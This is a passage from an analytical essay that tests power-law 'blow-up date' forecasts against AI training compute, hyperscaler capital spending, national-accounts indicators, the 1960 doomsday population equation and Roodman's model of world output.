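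|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the growth figures, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add. Multiplying the growth of the three factors gives 3.6-fold a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured for compute itself, because data on each factor is missing for a different set of models. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold. The share of chip capacity used may have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had data on it.

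Run length cannot keep growing at this pace, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date and that the developer chooses how long before that date, d, to begin. A longer run has more time to compute, but it also locks in older technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate r, the useful computation done by the deadline is proportional to d × e^(−rd). Setting the derivative to zero gives

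best length d = 1/r

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and computation per dollar 1.35-fold. The combined rate r is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length for a training run is 1/r, or 0.715 years, which is 8.6 months (own calculation). This matches Epoch AI's median, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the best length would fall below six months. The faster AI progress that a hyperbolic forecast assumes would therefore lower this ceiling on run length.

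Since 2020, training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects that, at this pace, runs will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year (own calculation, dividing by 1.53). Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. To keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, they would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, and this would only keep growth exponential.

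The number of chips is thus the factor that could most plausibly accelerate. It depends on how much companies spend and how many chips the world makes. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With run length also growing 1.4-fold a year, the compute used in a training run would grow 4.6-fold a year if the run kept a constant share of the world's chips, which is close to the actual trend. Once run length stops growing, 5-fold annual growth would require the largest run's share to rise 1.5-fold a year, or tenfold in five and a half years (own calculation).

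Leading companies can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production, which would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. But growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed, from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculates that making models a hundred times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in capacity each year. He considers this unrealistic because companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments. In Epoch AI's median projection from May 2025, compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Growth in investment in the largest cluster then falls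 from about 3-fold to 1.2-fold a year because of limits on power and chip manufacturing.

### A later change of regime

Someone who expects a takeoff can accept all of this but argue that it covers the wrong period. Since 2010, people have decided how much to spend, and human engineers have designed most of the chips and clusters. An exponent near one describes growth under those conditions, and it may change if AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI. The growth rate of compute changed abruptly around 2010, and an analyst extrapolating from the previous decades would have missed it.

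The reply is sound, but it means that the record since 2010 cannot date the takeoff. The record can supply at most the growth rate at the start of a new regime, while the regime's exponent and start date must come from elsewhere. If compute is growing 5-fold a year when the regime begins, an exponent of 1.5 puts the blow-up only 15 months later (own calculation). An acceleration in compute itself would also require new data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so one started on the first day of this regime would still be unfinished at the blow-up date.

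## Spending on data centres and the stock of capital

Companies pay for data centres well before those centres train any models, so an acceleration in compute should show up early in their accounts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four biggest builders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. Growth in their spending has sped up since 2024, so power-law fits give exponents above one and blow-up dates in the 2030s and 2040s. Small changes in the figures move those dates by years or remove them.

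### A training run, a year of spending and a stock

The cost of a training run is the price of the computing used to train one model. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a period on assets such as data centres and chips. The stock of capital is the value that remains from all past capex after wear and obsolescence. These quantities differ enormously in size, and a power-law exponent for one need not hold for the others.

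Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP that a dollar of hardware delivers. It assumed that a chip lasts two years and runs at 35% of its peak speed. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $25,000 and peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so on these assumptions it delivers 10^15 × 0.35 × 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, in its lifetime. A run of 10^27 FLOP therefore uses up the equivalent of 45,000 chips, or about $1.1 billion, before electricity, staff and failed experiments (own calculation). By comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data centre, the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. The four companies spent $416 billion in 2025, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts their spending over 25 years at $1.6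 trillion.

Epoch AI found that the cost of a training run grew 3.1-fold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, it grew only 1.6-fold a year, partly because the early AlphaGo runs were so big. Epoch AI then estimated when one run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US output in 2021. Extending the faster trend gave 2032. Its best guess, which started at $380 million in 2025 and used the slower rate, was 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. Both curves are exponential, so they cross the threshold on these dates but do not become infinite on any date. Dividing the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute since 2020 by the 1.35-fold growth in computation per dollar gives a rough updated rate of cost growth of 3.7-fold a year (own calculation).

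AI developers spend more on computing than their final training runs cost, because they also pay for experiments and for serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grows 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both companies rent most of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so adding their spending to the builders' capex would count much of the hardware twice.

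### Yearly spending since 2019

The next table follows two fixed groups of companies, in billions of dollars. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), the figure for 2021 from the 2022 edition, and the figure for 2022 from the 2023 edition. The four-company totals come from the 2024 retrospective for 2023 and from the 2025 retrospective for 2024 and 2025. For those three years, the smaller group's figures are the four-company totals minus Meta's spending (own calculation from Meta's growth rates). The figures for 2026 are the companies' October guidance.

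| Year | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Growth | The same with Meta | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 73.5 | | | |
| 2020 | 97 | 32% | | |
| 2021 | 124 | 28% | | |
| 2022 | 127 | 2.5% | | |
| 2023 | 127 | 0% | 155 | |
| 2024 | 212 | 67% | 251 | 62% |
| 2025 | 344 | 62% | 416 | 66% |
| 2026 | 585–595 | 72% | 720–740 | 75% |

For the three companies, the local exponent is 0.5 for the first pair of steps and −16 for the next, when growth almost stopped. Spending did not grow in 2023, so the logarithm of the growth rate is undefined and the exponent cannot be calculated. The method is poorly suited to company budgets because it fails whenever growth pauses for a year.

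Averaging over longer periods removes the nonsense values but not the problem. The three companies' spending grew at a continuous rate of 0.182 a year from 2019 to 2022 and 0.512 from 2023 to 2026. Between the midpoints of those periods, the start of 2021 and the start of 2025, ln c rose by 1.04 (own calculation):

local exponent = 1 + ln(0.512/0.182)/1.04 = 1.99

time left = 1/(0.99 × 0.512) = 1.97 years

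That calculation puts the blow-up in December 2026. The four companies' guidance implies that they will spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter of 2026, roughly the same as in the third quarter. As with training compute around 2010, the calculation wrongly fits a smooth curve to a single upward step.

The next table uses only the years after that step (own calculation). Comparing spending in 2025 and 2026 gives the growth rate at about the start of 2026, so the time to the takeoff date is counted from then.

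| Steps compared | Growth | Local exponent | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, to 2024 and to 2025 | 62%, 66% | 1.10 | 2045 |
| To 2025 and to 2026, January guidance ($640 billion) | 66%, 54% | 0.66 | none |
| To 2025 and to 2026, October guidance, low end | 66%, 73% | 1.16 | 2037 |
| To 2025 and to 2026, October guidance, midpoint | 66%, 75% | 1.20 | 2034 |
| To 2025 and to 2026, October guidance, high end | 66%, 78% | 1.24 | 2033 |
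| To 2026 and to 2027, if 2027 reaches $1 trillion | 75%, 37% | −0.3 | none |
| TrendForce's nine companies, to 2026 and to 2027 | 106%, 60% | 0.3 | none |

An analyst using this method would have found no blow-up date in January and a date of 2034 in October. Moving from one end of the October range to the other, a difference of $20 billion or less than 3% of the total, shifts the date by more than four years. Using the 84% rise in the third quarter instead of the full-year guidance gives 2031.

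TrendForce, a market research firm, adds Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to Fitzgerald's group. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and 60% more than that in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It previously forecast 50% growth for 2027, which would have put the exponent at about zero. The 2026 growth rate is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's figures. It implies that the nine spent $465 billion in 2025, which leaves $49 billion for the five companies outside his group. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts Oracle alone at $35 billion, which would leave only $14 billion for the other four. The two series probably define spending differently, so combining them would be unreliable.

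Both forecasts for 2027 imply a marked slowdown, but forecasts have been too low for some time. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, now expects worldwide data-centre capex to pass $1 trillion in 2026, having previously expected this in 2029. The four companies would have to spend $1.28 trillion in 2027 to keep their latest exponent at one (own calculation). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Google expects a significant increase, but neither gives a figure.

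A plain exponential has predicted spending better than analysts have. Epoch AI fitted one to the capital spending reported by the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% range of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars* extended the trend to $770 billion for 2026, when companies and analysts still expected less. The four companies' guidance plus Oracle's 2025 spending already comes to between $755 billion and $775 billion. The yearly increases of 62%, 66% and 75% also differ by little more than the width of Epoch AI's range. An exponent of one therefore fits the spending since 2023 about as well as can be determined from the data, though three yearly increases are too few to rule out 1.1 or 1.2.

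### Estimating the exponent from the stock

The growth equation is a natural fit for capital because investment is what makes the stock grow. Let K be the stock, I the yearly spending and δ the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Then

dK/dt = I − δK

If the capital stock K follows dK/dt = k K^p, where dK/dt is net investment, a plot of the logarithm of net investment against ln K is a straight line with slope p. The earlier method plotted growth rates, so its slope was p − 1.

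Companies report I, not net investment. An analyst who uses I anyway gets a slope of

1 + (p − 1) × g/(g + δ)

where g is the stock's growth rate. Replacement spending is proportional to the stock, so it pulls the slope towards one. With p = 1.2, g = 0.5 and equipment that loses a sixth of its value each year, the slope is 1.15 (own calculation). The date survives the mistake if the analyst also uses I/K as the growth rate, since 1/(0.15 × 0.667) and 1/(0.2 × 0.5) are both 10 years. Combining the 1.15 with the true growth rate gives 13 years.

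Depreciation also changes the apparent acceleration in a single company's spending. Google's growth figures imply that its parent, Alphabet, spent about $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91.5 billion in 2025. Alphabet's filings, as reproduced by edgar.tools, show depreciation of $11.9 billion, $15.3 billion and $21.1 billion in those years. Gross spending grew 63% and then 74%, which gives a local exponent of 1.24 and a blow-up date in 2032. Net investment, which subtracts depreciation, grew 83% and then 89%, which gives an exponent of 1.07 and a date in 2046 (own calculation). Depreciation depends on how long assets are assumed to last, which is uncertain. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and between seven and 40 for data centres, while Epoch AI's cost estimate assumed that developers replace chips after two years.

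A stock can also produce a false exponent when old assets make up much of it. Suppose that spending grows at a constant rate r and that the stock includes an amount K₀ from an earlier, slower period. Without depreciation, K = K₀ + I/r, and the slope of ln I against ln K is

1 + r K₀/I

The slope is above one even though spending is purely exponential, and it falls towards one as new assets outweigh the old. For the four companies, cumulative spending of $1.6 trillion at the end of 2025 and the midpoint of the guidance for 2026 give a slope of 1.9 from 2024 to 2025 and 1.7 from 2025 to 2026, which puts the blow-up in 2030 (own calculation). If spending had grown by exactly 70% a year since 2024, the slopes would have been 1.9 and 1.6. Almost all of the apparent hyperbolic growth comes from data centres and warehouses that the companies built before the AI boom.

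Computing power is a cleaner measure of the capital stock because it excludes warehouses. Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Nvidia sold about 77,000 in the last quarter of 2022, 450,000 a year later and 832,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Plotting those sales against the total sold since the start of 2022, on logarithmic axes, gives a slope of 1.1 for the first interval and 0.6 for the second (own calculation). Both slopes are a little too low because the total leaves out chips sold before 2022.

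Growth in spending has sped up slightly, but growth in the computing power added each year has slowed, and the slowdown has lasted. Across all makers, yearly growth in the computing power sold has fallen from 6-fold to 2.5-fold since 2023, which implies an exponent of about 0.7 for those sales (own calculation). Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of computing power has passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

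### Prices, other businesses and promises

Rising prices can make spending accelerate even when the quantity bought does not. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by almost 36%. Revenue per server would then rise by about 41% (own calculation). Some of that increase pays for more powerful machines, but TrendForce also attributes it to shortages, especially of memory, and to advance payments that suppliers demand.

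Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed about $25 billion of the company's planned $190 billion in spending for 2026 to higher component prices, according to Earnings Podcasts. Microsoft has since cut its guidance to $170 billion, and late deliveries account for the last $5 billion of the drop. If the $25 billion still applies, removing it from the four companies' total lowers the latest exponent from 1.20 to 1.08 and moves the blow-up date from 2034 to 2048. If all four paid the same 13% extra, the exponent is 0.6 and there is no blow-up date (own calculation). The calculation assumes that prices were normal in 2025, so it overstates the correction if shortages had already begun by then.

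Spending unrelated to AI also distorts the growth curve. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2021 that only half of cloud companies' capex over the previous year went on data centres. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) ties about 75% of the 2026 total directly to AI. If AI spending grows exponentially while other spending stays constant, the total's growth rate rises as AI's share grows, which looks like an exponent above one. If, for illustration, $80 billion a year of the four companies' spending is unrelated to AI, the rest was $75 billion in 2023, $171 billion in 2024, $336 billion in 2025 and $650 billion in 2026. The local exponents for the rest are 0.73 and 0.97, compared with 1.10 and 1.20 for the total (own calculation). The $80 billion figure is plausible, since Amazon alone spent $38 billion outside its cloud business in 2025.

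Announced commitments are less suitable than actual spending for fitting a growth curve, because they cover many years and are made in large, irregular amounts. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Its capex for all of 2026 will be around $200 billion. Dell, which makes servers, reported $16.4 billion of AI server revenue in the quarter to July, $60.9 billion of new orders and a $95 billion backlog. Using revenue for early years and orders for the latest one would make Dell's growth look explosive.

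Leases cause errors in the other direction. About a quarter of Microsoft's 2025 capex, $29 billion, came through finance leases, which cash figures leave out. Meta has a 20% share of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings. Most of that cost may therefore never appear in its capex. If such arrangements spread, reported capex will slow even if construction doesn't.

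### Limits on spending

Until recently the companies paid for data centres out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI found that the five largest companies' cash capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. Extending both trends, it expected capex to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The crossing stayed between the second and fourth quarters when the cash-flow fit started at different dates.

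Events have followed that forecast fairly closely. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more on capex than their operations brought in. The four companies' combined free cash flow (what is left after capex) was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. According to The Decoder, Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes a general turn towards debt, share sales and leasing.

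Borrowing can keep spending growing for a while, but the amounts needed soon become very large. The four companies' operations generated $580 billion in cash in 2025. If that grows 23% a year and capex grows 72%, they will need about $380 billion of outside money or savings in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028 (own calculation, applying the five-company trends to four). These figures assume exponential growth. Capex would grow faster on the curve with p = 1.2, reaching about $1.4 trillion in 2027.

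The investment may pay for itself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) objects that Epoch AI's extrapolation leaves out any effect of AI on cash flow, and notes that Microsoft's AI business had grown 123% to $37 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies rose more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes the company's cloud business can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Revenue growing at these rates could support much more borrowing. But 40% is well below 72%, and sustaining hyperbolic growth would require the growth rate of cash flow to keep rising as the companies got bigger.

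World output, assumed here to stay at roughly $120 trillion a year, sets a harder limit. On the p = 1.2 curve, the four companies would spend a tenth of it by early 2030 and all of it by late 2031, three years before the blow-up date. With steady growth of 72% a year, they would reach the same points in 2031 and 2035 (own calculations). Neither curve can hold for that long unless AI makes the world economy grow far faster, in which case the takeoff would be under way before the blow-up date.

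Investment can shift from other industries to AI for some time before total investment has to rise. Analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to account for 52% of capex by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). From 52%, their share could not double again, because it would exceed 100%. Epoch AI argues that with AI capex near $1 trillion a year, any acceleration in the production of computing power would now require "dramatic economic changes".

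### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Changes on that scale should be visible in national accounts. Nordhaus (2021) looked for them there in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which defines an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model behind the tests in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. Labour is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The crucial assumption is an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital. When this elasticity is above one and capital becomes cheaper, firms replace enough workers with capital that capital's share of income rises. Eventually labour hardly matters, output is proportional to effective capital, and growth accelerates.

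The model yields six predictions:

- capital substitutes readily for labour
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- the ratio of capital to output rises
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital
- a growing part of productivity growth escapes the standard accounts

Hanson counts four of the six as rejected, because the best estimates had the opposite sign. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The trends in capital and information technology were compatible with a singularity, but only one a century or more away.

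Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reruns the exercise on current data. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's indicators and added nine, including interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way a transformation would move it. Once growth depends on capital alone, each unit of capital may produce more, which would lower the ratio. As of July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral indicators included growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that neither extra labour nor extra capital explains). The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

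The two indicators with strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, but neither shows an acceleration. The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped at the indicator's 2010 level. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild evidence. An indicator can therefore score highly by continuing to rise as it did before, and the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. This test is a reasonable way to look for a slow shift towards capital, but it can't show that growth is speeding up.

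Passing all six of Nordhaus's tests would not establish a blow-up date. When labour no longer matters in his model, capital follows dK/dt = sAK, where s is the share of output invested and A is the productivity of capital. Capital therefore grows at the rate sA. With A rising 10% a year, that growth rate also rises 10% a year, so it doubles about every seven years but never becomes infinite. This is the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues. Capital becomes infinite at a finite date only if A rises with K itself, in proportion to K^(p−1) with p above one, and none of the six tests measures that dependence.

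## World population and output over two thousand years

A few years of company accounts can hardly show whether growth speeds up with size. Records of world population and output cover thousands of years, though the early figures are rough. They have also been used to calculate a famous blow-up date, Friday, 13 November 2026, which has since passed.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted that date from past population growth. They started from *dN/dt = aN*, where *N* is the number of people and *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. This gives an S-shaped curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

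People might be different, the three suggested, because they communicate. In the language of game theory, animals that cannot communicate play against one another, while people can form coalitions until the whole population plays as one side against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, a rises with N. They tried

a = a₀ N^(1/m)

which makes the exponent p equal to 1 + 1/m, and the solution is

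N = K / (t* − t)^m

A literature search found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Any that seemed merely to copy another were discarded, and the curve was fitted by least squares. The fit gave m = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, and typically missed the population figures by about 7%. That makes p about 2.01, with a standard error of 0.009 (own calculation), so each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before t*.

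Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about 10 years. These errors are about a quarter of the time then left until the date for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for von Foerster's group (own calculation). The group didn't show how it calculated the errors, and nobody in Charlemagne's time had a count of the world's people.

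They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the equation is meaningless when people don't communicate with each other.

The paper's practical proposal was birth control. It argued that hunger was unlikely to stop population growth, because technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations. Instead, it said, the great-great-grandchildren of its generation would "be squeezed to death." It called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births level with deaths. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

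### The curve and the population since 1960

The curve stayed close to the actual population for about three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the world had roughly 3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern dates its first loss of accuracy to around 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The gap then widened quickly. The curve gives 6.9 billion for the start of 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion, and more than 25 billion by 2020 (Newkey-Burden, 2026, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*). For the middle of 2023 it gives 54 billion, while the actual population was 8.06 billion (own calculation for the curve). A month before the predicted day, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion.

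The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. In 1968 the population was growing faster than the curve, which implies growth of 1.7% for that year and does not pass 2.1% until 1979 (own calculation). The extra people added by this faster growth kept the total near the curve for a quarter of a century after the growth rate peaked. From 1968 onwards the local exponent was below one, because the growth rate was falling while the population rose. If a forecaster had kept p at 2.01 and put the latest growth rate into the formula for the time left, a forecast made in 1968 would have given a date of about 2016, and one made in 2020 a date of about 2115 (own calculation).

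Population growth slowed because women had fewer children. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The three engineers had asked for a cut of about that size, and it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

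There is some dispute about how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the date. Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and he points to the margin of error of five and a half years. The fitted value, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but that margin would have allowed almost any day. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). He argues that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and that the real subject was how complex systems regulate themselves and adapt, which makes their past a poor guide to their future.

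The 1960 text only partly supports him. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its closing pages urge people to control their numbers. But it also states without irony that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it describes a control mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to set up. The authors probably did not expect infinitely many people, but they do seem to have expected growth to keep accelerating unless somebody deliberately stopped it, and this expectation also proved wrong.

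Demographers attacked the forecast at once. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a news story from the journal *Science*, reports their objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The objection is correct, but it rules out only the last year and a half of the curve, because the doubling time does not drop below nine months until about May 2025 (own calculation). The public health expert Harold Dorn made a better criticism in 1962, when he predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but population totals stayed close to the curve for another thirty years.

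### A refit that points to 2030

Newer data have not moved the date much, if one fits only the right centuries. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His basic equation adds a hyperbolic term to an exponential one:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. As N increases, the second term becomes dominant, so the local exponent rises from one towards two. For the period up to 1700, he found T = 2,800 years and a blow-up in the year 3130. Around 1693, the population switched to a much faster curve of the same form, with about four times the yearly increase in people and a blow-up in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

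Yakovenko's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. They imply that someone who fitted a curve to the population record in 1600 would have predicted a date about 1,100 years too late, ten times the error that the 1960 paper gave for Elizabeth. The curve that gives a date in the 2020s or 2030s fits only the period from 1700 to 2000.

Yakovenko plots 1/N against time, because hyperbolic growth with p = 2 then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date. The real data follow the line until about 2000 and then bend away above it. He therefore does not predict a blow-up in 2030. Instead he replaces the straight line with a curve that approaches zero and turns back:

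1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²) / C

With τ = 32 years, this gives a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula is symmetrical about t*, so it has to peak there and then decline as fast as it rose. The data up to 2023 do not establish that population will follow this pattern. DeGeurin reports a population of 8.3 billion, already slightly above the predicted peak four years before it is due, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are a little lower than the UN's.

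The choice of 2030 is also uncertain. Johansen and Sornette's fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050, which used data up to 2000, have exponents of 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88 (own conversion). Yakovenko prefers 2030 because his formula cannot match the population since 2000 with the later dates. A formula that rounds off the singularity differently might well favour a different date.

### People, ideas and more people

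The economist Michael Kremer, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, gave the 1960 equation a firmer economic basis in 1993 by combining two earlier ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that when people produce more than they need to live, the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Simon Kuznets had pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use.

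A simple version of the model shows how the two ideas lead to p = 2. Let P be population and A the level of technology, and let output be A × P^α, with α below one because land is fixed. If income per person stays at subsistence, output must remain proportional to P, so A must be proportional to P^(1−α). Technology then grows 1−α times as fast as population. Now suppose that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, so that the growth rate of technology is qP. Population must then grow at the rate qP/(1−α), which gives

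dP/dt = [q/(1−α)] P²

More people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. This gives an exponent p of two. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so that technology grows at the rate qP × A^(−β), p becomes 2 − β(1−α) (own calculation). With α = 2/3, p is 1.67 when β = 1 and stays above one as long as β is below three, so ideas could become considerably harder to find without ending the acceleration.

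Kremer tested the equation on population estimates reaching back a million years. He related the growth rate in each interval to the population at the start of that interval and estimated p at about 2.03 or 2.22, depending on the specification. The 2.22 estimate, with a standard error of 0.11, comes from data that stop in 1960, just before growth slowed.

His mechanism also helps explain why the pattern later broke down, since the feedback needs extra output to become extra people. The economist Oded Galor argues that advancing technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. According to a reply to Roodman's essay, people stop having larger families in response to economic progress once their income passes some level, and Kremer adjusted his model to allow for this.

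The predicted date was wrong even though the exponent p was estimated precisely. The 1960 estimate of p was about 110 standard errors above one, which would have fixed the date to within about seven months if error in p had been the only source of uncertainty (own calculation from the error formula for the time left). But a standard error measures scatter around a curve on the assumption that the process behind the curve continues. The curve had fit for centuries, but then families changed what they did with rising incomes. No amount of extra population data from before 1960 would have revealed that change, and a forecaster would have needed evidence about how output affected births.

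### World output with random shocks

Economic output might keep accelerating even with fewer births, because smaller families can still produce more. Roodman fitted the growth equation to gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

Earlier fits had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated the distance from each point to the curve as an error. Roodman put chance into the growth process itself. With c for output, his equation is

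dc = (k c^p + δc) dt + σ √(c × c^p) dW

The first term is the usual power law. The second, when δ is negative, describes the gradual decay of what an economy has built up. The third adds a small random step, dW, at every instant, scaled by σ. A shock changes c and therefore the growth rate from then on, so a plague can delay later growth and an early invention can bring it forward. Of Roodman's 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one blows up by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

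Roodman chose this form of noise for convenience. If x = c^(1−p), then x follows a random process that financial economists already understand, and output becomes infinite when x reaches zero, so he could calculate probabilities exactly. Oddly, the assumption also makes a typical annual percentage shock about 19 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE (own calculation), only because the economy is larger. Roodman acknowledges that tying the noise to the growth term may misstate how random economic history has been.

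Roodman's preferred estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a 2022 model of AI investment later used the same exponent. Starting from output in 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the probability that no blow-up ever happens is 1 in 10^69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, reports that the model gives even odds of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

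The next table shows how the result changes with the data.

| Data | Exponent p | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient figures lowered | 1.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient figures raised | 1.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
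| Preferred output series, ending in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | about 1.5 | 2175 |

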